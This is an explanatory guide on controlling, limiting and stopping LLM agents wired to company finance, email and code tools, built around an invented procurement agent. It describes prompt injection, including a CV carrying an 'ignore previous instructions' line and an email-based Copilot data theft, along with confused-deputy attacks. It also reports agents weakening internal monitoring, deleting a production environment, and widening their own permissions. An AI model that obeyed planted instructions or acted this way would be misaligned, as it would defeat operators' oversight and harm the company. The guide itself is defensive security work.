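# Controlling and stopping LLM agents connected to internal company tools

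## How an agent acts through company tools

An LLM agent combines a large language model, which produces text, with ordinary software that runs the model in a loop and turns some of its text into actions, such as looking up a record, sending an email or merging code. Companies now connect agents to their own email, finance, code and ticketing systems, where the agents read and change records. The organisation that deploys an agent, called its operator, is responsible for what the agent does there. Controlling the agent means deciding who may connect it to which systems, what it may do once connected, and how to stop it partway through a job.

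The example throughout is an invented procurement agent. It reads incoming invoices, checks them against purchase orders in the finance system, emails vendors about discrepancies and releases payments. It starts five other agents, called sub-agents, and gives each one part of this work. Each sub-agent makes 20 requests a minute to the company's tools, so together they make 100 a minute, or one every 0.6 seconds.

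### One call, from request to result

Suppose an employee in accounts payable asks an agent to pay the approved invoices due on Friday. The harness, which is the software around the model, builds a prompt from the employee's request, the operator's standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools, and sends it to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. The harness executes any requested call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

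The model only outputs the name of a tool and some arguments, such as `get_invoice` and the invoice number 4471. Conventional programs do everything after that, including accessing the finance system, and the operator can inspect, change or switch off those programs.

The call then passes to a connector, the configured link between the agent and another system. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which an MCP client on the agent's side calls tools that an MCP server offers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes how the client asks the server for a list of tools, the model selects one, and the client sends the server the tool's name and arguments. The standard calls tools "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them without a person picking each one. It also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able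 to deny a call. However, a person cannot read every call if an agent makes 100 a minute.

A company can place a gateway on this stretch of the path, a server that all the traffic must pass through. The standard's current revision, announced in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), made gateways easier to build by requiring every HTTP request to carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can route or block a call without opening the message. Most arguments stay inside the message, so a gateway that reads only headers can identify the procurement agent's call to `release_payment` but can't read the amount or payee unless the server's developers marked those arguments for copying into headers.

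Requests can also carry a credential. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, so an operator has to find out whether a given server checks tokens at all. If the server follows the standard, the client must attach an access token to every HTTP request, and the server must check that the token was issued for that server. The server returns HTTP status 401 if the token is invalid or expired, and 403 if the token is valid but has too few permissions.

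If the token passes, the server sends the request to the finance system, and the result returns through the client to the harness, which adds it to the prompt. Refusals return the same way. Model Context Protocol recommends that clients show the model any error a tool reports, so that the model can adjust the call and retry. It also recommends that, when a token has too few permissions, a client acting for a user request one with more. The loop therefore continues after a refusal, with the refusal as further input, and the agent may look for another way to get the invoice paid.

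### From one call to a chain

A chain is a sequence of tool calls in which each result shapes the next call. One of the procurement sub-agents might read invoice 4471, find that its total exceeds the purchase order, email the vendor, read the reply, correct the record and release the payment. Nobody wrote that sequence in advance, and a different reply from the vendor would have led to a different one. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, before it hands control back to the user.

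Chains of tool calls leave records behind in company systems. MCP no longer has sessions, so a server that needs to relate one call to the next returns an identifier, which the model repeats in later calls. The procurement agent might open a payment batch with one call, add invoices over the next forty calls, and release the batch with a final call. If someone halts the agent after the thirtieth invoice, the incomplete batch stays in the finance system, where another agent or a clerk could release it.

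### Tokens, scopes and least privilege

The tokens on this path come from OAuth, the standard that lets a program use someone's account without holding their password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft of the standard's next version, defines an access token as a credential that represents a specific authorization, with a limited lifetime and scope. The scope is the set of named permissions attached to the token. With a read-only scope, the procurement agent could look up invoices but not alter them. The system that receives the token is responsible for enforcing that limit.

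Access tokens are short-lived so that a leaked one does limited damage. When one expires, the client can get a new one by sending a refresh token, a credential used only for this purpose, to the service that issues tokens. That service is often the company's identity provider (its central sign-in service). The client never sends the refresh token to the finance system. If someone cancels the access token but not the refresh token, the agent is interrupted only until the client gets a new access token.

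Hardt and colleagues explain that in OAuth, the issuing service evaluates policy only when it creates an access token. The receiving system then only has to validate the token, rather than consult a policy on every call. This suits an agent less well than an application that does the same few things all day. If the procurement agent's tokens lasted an hour, its five sub-agents could make 6,000 calls based on decisions made at the start of that hour.

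The usual guide to what a token should allow is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* why this rule is hard to apply to agents. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the necessary permissions in advance. An agent gets its tasks as written instructions, and the permissions it needs vary with the task. If it is told to comment on one numbered issue in a code repository, it needs only to reach that issue and write in the comment box. If it is then asked to summarise the issue, it needs a different set of permissions. They observe that in practice an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whatever the task. The procurement agent would therefore keep its payment rights even while chasing a missing purchase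 order by email.

### What a valid credential leaves open

Even a well-chosen scope can specify only kinds of action, not the reasons for them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, illustrates this by comparing how an employee, a conventional program and an agent handle the same invoice work. The employee compares the invoice with the purchase order and the vendor record, notices anything odd and decides whether to escalate. The program applies fixed rules and stops when an input falls outside them. The agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its tools, and adapts when information is missing.

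An employee, a program and an agent all handle an ordinary approved invoice the same way. They act differently when the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The employee recognises the renewal as a new commitment and refers it to a superior. The program has no rule for renewals and stops. The agent may infer that invoices cannot go out for signature without the subscription, and try to pay for it. The vendor may well be approved and the amount within the limit, so checking the vendor or the amount would not stop the payment. But the company asked the agent to process invoices, and a renewal is a contract with legal consequences.

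OpenAI would tie the agent's authority to its task and require approval from outside the agent for any new commitment. The case is an illustration that assumes a conscientious employee and gives no figures on how often agents overstep like this. The reasoning holds without figures, because a token can show that the agent may use the payment tool without showing that a particular payment is part of its job.

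### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An outsider can also give the agent a new task through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in data that a model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides text in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply.

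Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers learned to fix by marking user input so that the database can never execute it. Language models have no equivalent way to mark data, because they predict the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both instructions and data. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that began with an email containing a hidden prompt. When the recipient asked for a summary, Copilot searched for sensitive information and encoded it into a harmless-looking link, which sent the data to the attacker when the recipient clicked it.

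Since filtering will miss some attacks, David C favours limiting what a deceived model can do. He passes on the rule that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Anyone can email an invoice, so the procurement agent should have no more privileges than a stranger while it reads one. A design in which the same agent reads vendors' mail and releases payments breaks this rule. Giving the two jobs to different sub-agents would help, but information still has to pass between them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model that follows no planted instruction can still copy poisoned data, such as a false bank account number on an invoice, into a tool's arguments.

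Security engineers call this general pattern a confused deputy, an older term for a trusted program that someone with fewer rights manipulates into using its own rights on their behalf. In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre published guidance on AI agents, written with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In one scenario from the guidance, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract repositories to reduce friction, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and, through carefully worded requests, uses the agent's privileges to modify contracts and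 approve payments. These actions trigger no alerts because they look like the trusted agent's routine work in the audit log.

An agent can cause harm even without hidden text or broken tools. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. It has permission to delete the logs, and nobody set up a check on whether the insider does too.

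The agencies conclude from these constructed scenarios, and from the immaturity of the available defences, that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that releases payments hardly fits that description. OpenAI, which sells agents, considers routine invoice payment a suitable job if an independent check takes place before the money moves. An operator who goes ahead with the procurement agent is siding with OpenAI, and must rely on that check and on being able to stop the agent when it fails.

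### Three powers over the agent

People can control an agent in three ways. They can change what it is connected to, for instance by adding the payroll system or removing email. They can permit or refuse a given action, such as paying invoice 4471. They can also halt the agent, whatever it is doing. Using one of these controls does not accomplish the others. On halting, OpenAI notes that ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already underway.

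Each power has its own places on the path of a call.

| Point on the path | Changing connections | Permitting an action | Halting the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The operator edits the list of tools it offers the model | The harness asks a person to confirm a call | The operator ends the loop |
| Model | None | Instructions influence the choice of action but enforce nothing | The operator cuts access to the model, so no new calls arise |
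| Connector and gateway | An administrator adds or removes a connector | The gateway checks the tool's name and, if it opens the message, the arguments | The gateway blocks all calls, though the loop keeps running |
| Token issuer | An administrator withdraws the connector's registration | The issuer decides which scopes to grant | The issuer refuses new tokens, though old ones may work until they expire |
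| Company system | The system's owner disables the agent's account | The system applies its own limits, such as a payment ceiling | None; the owner can only refuse the agent's requests |

A restriction at one of these points may not apply at the next. For example, Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, but Bolin warns that the sandbox doesn't cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own guardrails.

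Suppose a clerk notices that the procurement agent has sent a vendor's payment to the wrong account. Refusing `release_payment` calls at the gateway stops further payments by that route, but the sub-agents continue to email vendors. Ending the main agent's loop may leave the five sub-agents running if they run as separate processes. Removing the finance connector does not reverse a payment the bank has already accepted. The agent can make another 100 calls in each minute the clerk spends finding out who can use each of these controls.

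## Deciding who may add or change a connector

Anyone allowed to add connectors can expand what an agent can do. Managing a connector involves six decisions: proposing it, approving it, choosing which of its actions to allow, assigning it to groups of employees, building agents on it, and removing it. In a small company, one administrator might make all six. This is a problem because people who want a connector tend to see its benefits first. An accounts payable manager knows how many hours a finance connector would save, but may not know that it can also change vendors' bank details.

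### Roles for the procurement agent

The table below divides the decisions so that nobody both proposes and approves a connector, and the agent can do neither.

| Role | Propose | Approve | Set allowed actions | Assign to groups | Build agents | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts payable manager | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Agent builder | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Security reviewer | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
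| Platform administrator | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Finance-system owner | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Procurement agent and its sub-agents | No | No | No | No | No | No |

A proposal should list the connector's tools, its scopes, the server's version and who runs the server. The security reviewer then approves these details and can tell later if any of them has changed. The finance-system owner also creates the account that the connector uses, and the connector can't exceed that account's rights even if the platform administrator allows more.

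The security reviewer, the platform administrator and the finance-system owner can each remove the connector without the others' approval, because a mistaken removal only delays some invoices. Restoring it requires a new proposal and approval. The agent may report that it lacks a tool, but a person has to decide whether to propose adding it, because an instruction planted in a vendor's email could have prompted the report.

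All this takes several people's time, so a company that doesn't want to do it for every connector could let the platform administrator approve read-only ones without the others. This suits a calendar of public holidays better than a shared mailbox, because a read-only connector can still pass instructions from outsiders to the model.

### ChatGPT Enterprise

In ChatGPT Enterprise, only workspace Owners can create, delete or assign custom roles (named sets of permissions), according to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*. Admins may be able to edit existing roles. An Owner can also let a group's manager edit the group's roles. If two groups share a role, an edit by either manager changes it for both, so a marketing group's manager could change what procurement staff may do.

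A member has a permission if any of their roles turns it on, even if another role turns it off. An administrator who wants to keep temporary staff out of the finance system therefore has to check every role those people hold, directly or through groups. The exception is Lockdown Mode, a special role whose restrictions on web access and some apps apply regardless of what other roles grant. Role changes take up to five minutes to apply, and the five procurement sub-agents could make 500 calls in that time.

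A company that writes its own finance connector would add it as a custom MCP server. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains that admins can let chosen members connect such a server and test it privately, but only admins and owners can publish it to the workspace. This only partly matches the split between builder and reviewer, because one admin can both create a connection and publish it. The company has to prevent that itself, for example by having the security reviewer compare each published server with an approved request. Private tests can also include write actions, so a builder could change real finance records before anyone has approved the connector. The finance-system owner can avoid this by giving the builder an account on a test copy of the system.

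Once a connector is available, three settings govern it. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, which calls connectors apps, separates them as follows:

- Role access determines who can use the app.
- Action controls determine what the app can do.
- Permissions determine when ChatGPT asks the user before using the app.

For the finance app, the platform administrator could give access only to the accounts payable role, enable the action that reads invoices, and leave the action that releases payments disabled. With the permission "Always ask", ChatGPT would ask the employee before each read. Looser permissions let it read without asking, take low-risk actions without asking or, for some apps, do everything the action controls allow. A prompt is weaker protection than a disabled action, because a hurried employee can approve the prompt.

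The finance system's own authorization is separate from ChatGPT's settings. Consenting to a scope there does not turn on an action in ChatGPT, and changing ChatGPT's policy on new actions leaves existing consent in place. For Microsoft apps, some permissions need approval from an administrator of Entra, Microsoft's identity provider, who may not be the person who runs ChatGPT. The Entra administrator can only accept or cancel the whole request, because the consent screen has no tick boxes for individual permissions.

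An app's developer may add actions later, and OpenAI gives administrators three settings for them: enable all new actions, enable only new read actions, or disable new actions. Disabling new actions suits the procurement agent. Enabling only new read actions could still give it access to payroll records. None of these settings affects actions that are already on. Some apps have no action controls, so the administrator can decide only who may use the app.

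Employees could also bypass the workspace by connecting a work account to a personal ChatGPT account. On request, OpenAI Support can block new connections of this kind for accounts on the company's email domain. The block leaves existing connections in place and covers only a fixed list of apps, which includes Gmail, GitHub and Slack but no accounting system. A separate setting limits which email domains members can use when they connect an app inside the workspace. Leaving that list of domains empty allows every domain, but leaving the list of allowed shared drives empty in the Google Drive controls blocks every shared drive.

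### When the builder sets the controls

The permission prompts just described apply to conversations in ChatGPT but not to workspace agents, which are shared agents that can run on a schedule, in Slack or when another program triggers them. The person who builds a workspace agent sets its controls. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* states that write actions are set to "Always ask" by default, but that the builder can change them to "Never ask" for some apps.

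Suppose the platform administrator sets the finance app to "Always ask". An employee who pays an invoice from a conversation then gets a prompt. But the builder of the procurement agent can still choose "Never ask", which lets the agent release payments without a prompt. The builder has a practical reason to do so, since nobody is there to answer prompts when an agent runs overnight. An administrator who checks only the app's settings would see "Always ask" and might assume it covers the agent.

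The administrator keeps some control over what builders can do. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), administrators decide which apps and actions are available and can limit the parameters an action accepts across the workspace. Builders choose from what remains and can add limits for a single agent. If the procurement agent must never change a vendor's bank details, the administrator should turn that action off for the whole workspace, although employees who need it elsewhere will no longer be able to use it.

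Builders describe a restriction in ordinary language, and ChatGPT generates a rule for them to review. A rule might let the agent send email only to addresses at a given domain. These rules restrict what the agent requests, not what the connector returns. In OpenAI's example, an agent that may not search email for the word "confidential" can still receive a message containing it through another search.

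The builder also chooses whose account the agent uses. Each person who runs the agent can sign in with their own account, or everyone can share one that belongs to the agent. Slack agents must use shared connections. If the builder shares a personal account, anyone who can use the agent may be able to read and change things as the builder. For example, if the builder is allowed to release payments, a clerk who isn't could release one by asking the agent.

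OpenAI provides separate permissions for running agents, building them, publishing them to the company directory, and publishing them with personal or shared accounts. In the procurement example, the builder should have permission to run and build agents, and someone else should publish the agent after comparing its settings with the approved request. The builder can still run a private agent without permission to publish, so the workspace-wide limits must be tight enough for private agents too.

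A security reviewer can also watch for changes. OpenAI gives compliance software access to every agent's configuration and a log of every change to it, so the software could raise an alarm when a builder selects "Never ask". Ninety-nine per cent of log entries arrive within 30 minutes, but the procurement sub-agents could make 3,000 calls in that time. The alarm is therefore better for checking on builders than for preventing the first wrong payment.

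### Claude Enterprise

In Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations, owners can use custom roles to delegate eight areas of administration. One of them, Libraries, includes the right to add, edit and remove connectors. The same right covers shared plugins and skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks), and an owner cannot grant one without the others. An employee given this right to maintain the company's skills could therefore also add a payroll connector.

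Identity & Access is a more powerful area. Anyone who can manage it can create and edit groups and roles, and can give their own role an Owner's administrative rights. Anthropic advises reserving it for trusted security and IT administrators. The platform administrator in the role table above needs this permission to create groups and assign roles to them, but could also use it to take over everyone else's part. To limit this risk, the company can have the security reviewer check changes to roles, or leave the assignment of groups to an owner who does no other work on connectors.

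Claude lets a company set each connector tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each role. For example, a role could be allowed to search tickets in Jira, a work-tracking system, but blocked from every other Jira tool. The organisation also sets a policy for each tool. Claude takes the most permissive setting among a member's roles, then applies either that setting or the organisation's policy, whichever is stricter. If one role blocks `release_payment`, another always allows it, and the organisation's policy is "Needs approval", the member can use the tool with approval. To ensure that nobody can release a payment through Claude's connector, the administrator has to block the tool in the organisation's policy.

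These role settings apply only to members whose role is "Custom". Members with the ordinary User role see every connector the organisation has enabled, subject to its policy. No setting here covers connectors that employees run on their own machines, so the finance system has to block those connectors itself. If Claude cannot load the permissions, it denies access, which is safer than granting it.

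Organisations need to check the defaults when they first turn these controls on. Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans* explains that every existing role starts with "Always allow" for all connectors, so that nobody loses access, while a newly created role starts with "Needs approval". The setting for all connectors also covers any added later, so an unreviewed old role would have "Always allow" for a new finance connector as soon as someone added it, unless the organisation's policy was stricter. Role changes can take up to 15 minutes to take effect, which is enough time for 1,500 calls at the procurement agent's rate.

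### Connectors that carry their own credential

With Claude Tag, a product in public beta, people in a Slack channel give Claude tasks that it carries out using its own accounts in company systems. According to Anthropic's *Give Claude access to your tools*, only owners, people with a Claude Tag Admin permission and channel managers can add connectors to these systems, and channel managers do so from their channel's settings page. Anyone in a channel where a connector applies can use it through Claude. If a finance account is connected to a procurement channel, inviting a colleague to that channel also lets them use the account, even if the person inviting them only meant to share messages.

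When an administrator adds the first credential for a service from the main list of connectors, it works in every channel as soon as they save it. If they add it to a new bundle (a named set of connectors and other access) instead, it stays off until they choose where it applies. The procurement connector should go in a new bundle limited to one channel.

A connector's account in the finance system determines which records the connector can reach. Claude Tag has no setting for this, so Anthropic recommends creating a dedicated account with only the access the work needs. Administrators can also limit the credential to certain kinds of request, for example by allowing reads and refusing deletions.

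For some types of credential, a setup link lets one person enter the secret and another approve it. An administrator sends the link to a colleague, such as the finance-system owner, who signs in and enters the credential without needing an administrative role. The credential stays inactive until an administrator approves it. The software enforces this step, whereas most of the role table depends on people following a rule. An administrator who already has the secret can still enter it alone.

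### Microsoft's data policies

Employees use Microsoft's Power Platform to build apps, automated workflows and, in its Copilot Studio, agents. By default, everyone who builds there can use every connector, according to Microsoft's guidance on agents. Administrators can restrict this with data policies, which sort connectors into Business, Non-business and Blocked groups. Where a policy applies, nobody can use a Blocked connector, and Business connectors cannot share data with Non-business ones.

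Unlike the role settings in ChatGPT and Claude, the data policies control which connectors an agent can combine. For example, an agent cannot copy invoices from a finance system in the Business group to a personal file-storage service in the other group. The policies do not restrict how an agent combines connectors within the same group. If company email and the finance system are both in Business, a procurement agent with access to both can still read a false account number in a vendor's email and send a payment to it.

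Policies can differ between environments, which are separate spaces for apps and data. The company could build the sub-agent that reads email in an environment where a policy blocks the finance connector, and build the sub-agent that releases payments in another. According to Microsoft's *Configure data loss prevention policies for Power Platform*, setting a policy that covers several environments requires company-wide administrative rights, but the administrator of a single environment can set one there.

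A data policy applies both when someone builds an agent and when the agent runs. Microsoft's *Data policies* explains that a builder cannot save work that uses a blocked connector, and that the platform suspends existing apps, workflows and chatbots that break a new policy. The platform usually finishes enforcing a change within an hour, but can take 24 hours in a company with very many apps, workflows and chatbots. In that worst case, the procurement sub-agents could make 144,000 calls before the change took effect.

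Microsoft has also designed a stricter system, in which administrators list the connectors they allow for a group of environments and the platform blocks all others, including new ones, in apps, workflows and agents. According to a Microsoft notice republished by itelio, general release was set for June 4, 2026, but Microsoft has since disabled the feature and will announce a new date. A company can get much of the same effect from data policies. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Connectors and Data Loss Prevention policies*, part of a design for government systems, enables only selected standard Microsoft connectors.

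### How an approved connector changes

The security reviewer approves a connector as it stands on the day of the review. Its developer can later add a tool such as `change_bank_details`, reword the description of an existing tool, release new code or ask for a wider scope. Rewording can matter as much as new code, because the harness puts tool descriptions in the model's prompt. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. They also warn of attackers who publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones.

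For custom MCP servers, ChatGPT uses a frozen copy of the tools and inputs that an admin approved. Later changes are left out until an admin refreshes the list, which shows how each action has changed. New actions are off by default. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a refresh also brings in new descriptions and instructions from the server, so the reviewer has to read the wording as well as the names.

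The frozen copy covers the tools' definitions but not the server's code, so a developer could change what `get_invoice` returns without changing its definition. For published plugins, which bundle apps with skills, OpenAI continuously reviews tool updates instead of using this refresh. Customers then depend on that review and on their own setting for new actions.

Scopes can widen when a vendor reorganises its products. OpenAI merged its apps for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides into the Google Drive app, whose new actions may need additional consent from the company's Google administrator. These actions are off by default in ChatGPT Enterprise and on by default in ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller companies. Permission requests for Microsoft apps can also include actions marked "Upcoming", which do not work yet. If an administrator accepts them, a later tool may use that access without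 a new request.

The effect of a change that nobody reviews depends on the product's defaults.

| Product | What is new | Default |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | An app | Generally off |
| ChatGPT Business | An app | On |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | An action on a custom MCP server | Off, even after an admin refreshes the list |
| Claude Enterprise | A connector, for a role with one setting for all connectors | The role's existing setting |
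| Claude Enterprise | A connector, for a role with custom settings for each connector | Blocked |
| Claude Tag | The first credential for a service, from the main list | On in every channel |
| Power Platform data policies | A connector | Non-business group, unless an administrator chose another |

### Keeping changes under review

The six agencies advise the simplest remedy, which is to restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions that the operator regularly verifies as secure. The list needs to include versions because a tool's code can change while its name stays the same. The agencies also recommend a standard format for tool descriptions that avoids persuasive language, which would make suspicious rewording easier to notice. Their guidance gives no measurements of how much these steps reduce attacks.

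The operator can also pin a version, which means running a fixed release of the MCP server and moving to a newer one only after review. This covers code changes that a frozen list of tools misses. It works if the operator runs the server, or if the vendor lets customers stay on a given release. The drawback is that security fixes must also wait for review.

Companies that build their own harness often keep the list of servers and tools in a configuration file. They can store this file in a code repository, which records who changed what, and require a second person to approve each change. This protection fails if the agent can approve changes in that repository, because it could then write and merge a change that adds a connector for itself.

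Requiring fresh approval after every change takes the most time. If the security reviewer examines changes once a week, a new tool waits three and a half days on average. Delaying a change to an existing tool can do more harm. When a server's tools no longer match the frozen copy, calls from ChatGPT may fail until an admin approves the update, and OpenAI does not notify admins that an app needs review. If the finance vendor renames an argument on Thursday night, Friday's invoice run may fail, and the company might not find out until a supplier reports a missing payment.

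A reasonable compromise is to review security fixes and changes that break existing tools on the day they arrive, and leave new tools for the weekly review. The operator then needs an alert for failed calls, because the product does not send one. Settings also become outdated even when vendors change nothing, because employees move between groups and old test connectors stay enabled. OpenAI advises companies to regularly review their roles, enabled apps, write actions and the domains allowed for sign-in.

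### Agents and their own permissions

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise operators to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. They would also ban unapproved delegation that lacks an expiry time and a record of who granted what. Under these rules, a sub-agent paying Friday's invoices for the procurement agent could receive payment rights for that batch only, and the procurement agent could not give it a right that nobody had approved.

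An agent may seek more access without hostile intent. If one of its tools can grant a permission it lacks, using that tool is an obvious way to finish the job. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. An agent could similarly misread a prompt instruction to leave permissions alone, so the operator has to remove its ability to change them.

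It is easy to overlook the ways an agent can gain more access. An agent that acts through an administrator's account has the administrator's rights. Microsoft offers a connector to the administrative interface of Power Platform, which no agent in the procurement workflow needs. An MCP client can also request a token with broader permissions, which the issuing service should refuse unless a person approves it.

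Claude Tag has a milder version of the problem. A channel member can ask Claude to add a plugin from the company's library, and Claude adds it once someone in the channel confirms. The plugin contains instructions but no credential. However, the agent still helps extend its own abilities, and the person who asked may be the one who confirms. Under the role table above, an administrator would set "Channel member edits" to "Block" to turn off these requests.

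The agencies also recommend logging privilege changes and auditing them regularly. The security reviewer could compare the procurement agent's current scopes with the approved list each week. Any difference without a matching approval needs an explanation, whoever made the change.

### Testing each role

To test the controls, someone in each role tries to add a connector and to widen a scope. The connector should lead to an empty test system. The scope should be one the procurement agent lacks, such as permission to edit vendor records, and the finance-system owner should apply it only to a test account.

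| Role | Tries to add the connector | Tries to widen the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts payable manager | Can file a request but finds no way to publish | Can file a request; the scope stays the same |
| Agent builder | Can connect privately to the test system but cannot publish | Cannot enable the action or consent to the scope |
| Security reviewer | Can approve a colleague's request; the request system rejects the reviewer's own | Can approve a colleague's request but cannot carry it out |
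| Platform administrator | Can publish; publishing without an approved request alerts the security reviewer | Can enable the action, but the finance system still refuses the call |
| Finance-system owner | Cannot publish | Can grant the scope, but the action stays off on the agent platform |
| Procurement agent and each sub-agent | Has no tool for it; a direct request fails and leaves a log entry | The token issuer refuses; the existing token keeps its scope, and the attempt leaves a log entry |

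In this test, the platform administrator can publish the connector because ChatGPT and Claude both let an administrator with enough privileges add one alone. The alert is the control in that case, so the test fails if the security reviewer does not receive it.

Testers should wait for each setting to take effect before judging the result: five minutes for a role in ChatGPT, 15 minutes for one in Claude and up to a day for a Microsoft data policy. They should also test an action each role is allowed to take, as OpenAI recommends after a policy change, because a connector that is broken for everyone would pass every test that checks whether access is blocked. Anthropic suggests testing people who belong to several groups, and offers a view of each member's combined permissions that shows which role grants each permission.

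The agent needs two tests. In the first, a tester asks it in plain words to add the connector and to obtain the wider scope. A refusal doesn't show that the agent lacks the permissions, and different wording or a planted instruction might get another answer. In the second, an engineer sends the same requests with the agent's own credential and without the model. If either request succeeds, the agent can extend its own access, even if the model refused in the first test.

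## Giving the agent an identity and limited credentials

An engineer can send requests with the agent's own credential only if the agent has one. An agent may instead use the permissions of the employee who runs it, or share an account with other programs. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that teams often don't decide which of these arrangements to use. This becomes apparent during an incident, when the logs may show which tool ran but not who authorised it or under what role.

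### Whose rights the agent uses

| | Borrowed user rights | Own identity | Shared service account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the logs show | The employee's name, and the agent's only if the system also records which program called | The agent's name, and the employee's only if the agent passes it on | The account's name, whichever program used it |
| What the company can cancel separately | The agent's token, if it is separate from the employee's session | The agent's access alone | Nothing smaller than the account, which cuts off every program using it |
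| What a hijacked agent can reach | Whatever the employee can, within the token's scopes | Whatever the agent's account can, no matter who asked | Whatever any program on the account needs |

An agent can use an employee's access rights in two ways. It can run inside the employee's signed-in session, in which case the finance system cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. Or the employee can consent to a separate OAuth token for the agent, which the company can cancel while the employee keeps working. Either way, the agent may receive rights that the employee has for other work. For example, a finance manager who can edit payroll gives that ability to an agent meant only to handle invoices, unless the token's scopes exclude it.

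An agent with its own identity has an account that nobody else uses. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) describes a version of this for agents on Windows PCs, a separate workspace in which Windows attributes every action to the agent and not to the user. An agent with its own account can also work overnight, when no employee is signed in. Model Context Protocol supports this through an optional extension, OAuth Client Credentials, which lets a program authenticate as itself.

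An agent with its own identity has the same rights no matter who is asking, which is a weakness. The security vendor Corgea describes this problem for MCP servers in *MCP security best practices*. If a server uses its own broad privileges instead of the requesting user's, a user with few rights can reach data through it that they should not have.

A service account is an account made for software. Sharing one among several programs is convenient but has few other benefits. If the procurement agent and the nightly payroll export use the same password, the company can't lock out the agent without stopping the export. Microsoft warns that shared secrets make revocation slow and incomplete.

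Sharing an account also weakens a protection for unfinished jobs. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises servers to store the identifier of an open job, such as a payment batch, with the verified user's ID and to reject the identifier if anyone else sends it. If all five procurement sub-agents use one account, the server treats them as the same user, so the sub-agent that reads vendors' mail could add an invoice to the batch that the payment sub-agent opened.

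The best setup for the procurement agent is therefore a separate identity for each sub-agent, plus a record of the employee it is working for. The company can then disable the payment sub-agent while the others keep matching invoices, but it has to maintain five accounts instead of one. Microsoft recommends giving every agent identity a stated purpose and a named owner, who handles approvals and incidents.

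Microsoft also lists the details that a log needs. For a payment, for example, an entry would identify the payment sub-agent, the role and scope it used, invoice 4471, the release of the payment, the accounts payable manager it acted for, and the time. It would also include a correlation ID, a number that links the main agent's request to the tool call and to the finance system's record. A log of only the model's replies would not show whether any money moved.

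### An outage at Amazon

A disputed incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS) shows what can happen when an agent works with a person's permissions. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report, in which four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a customer-facing system, and Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

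Amazon rejected this account and attributed the interruption to user error in the form of a misconfigured role. It said the event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. Cost Explorer helps customers track their spending. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

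Amazon employees also told the newspaper that another coding tool, Amazon Q Developer, had played a part in a second incident. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS entirely false. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment in the December event.

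In each account, someone's permissions were too broad. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem, and the role's permissions would have allowed that. It also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. But an engineer who can delete an environment may never consider doing so to fix a fault, whereas an agent may choose any action its permissions allow, so unused permissions become a greater risk when an agent inherits them.

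Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. A separate identity for Kiro, without the right to delete environments, could have prevented the reported deletion even with the engineer's role misconfigured. But an agent's own role can also become too broad. Microsoft describes teams that start an agent with read-only access, later ask it to fix the problems it finds, and then grant it more access than they intended.

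### Three limits on every action

A stricter rule allows an action only if the user and the agent both have the right to take it and the task requires it. If one of these three limits is too broad, the others can still block an action that it wrongly allows.

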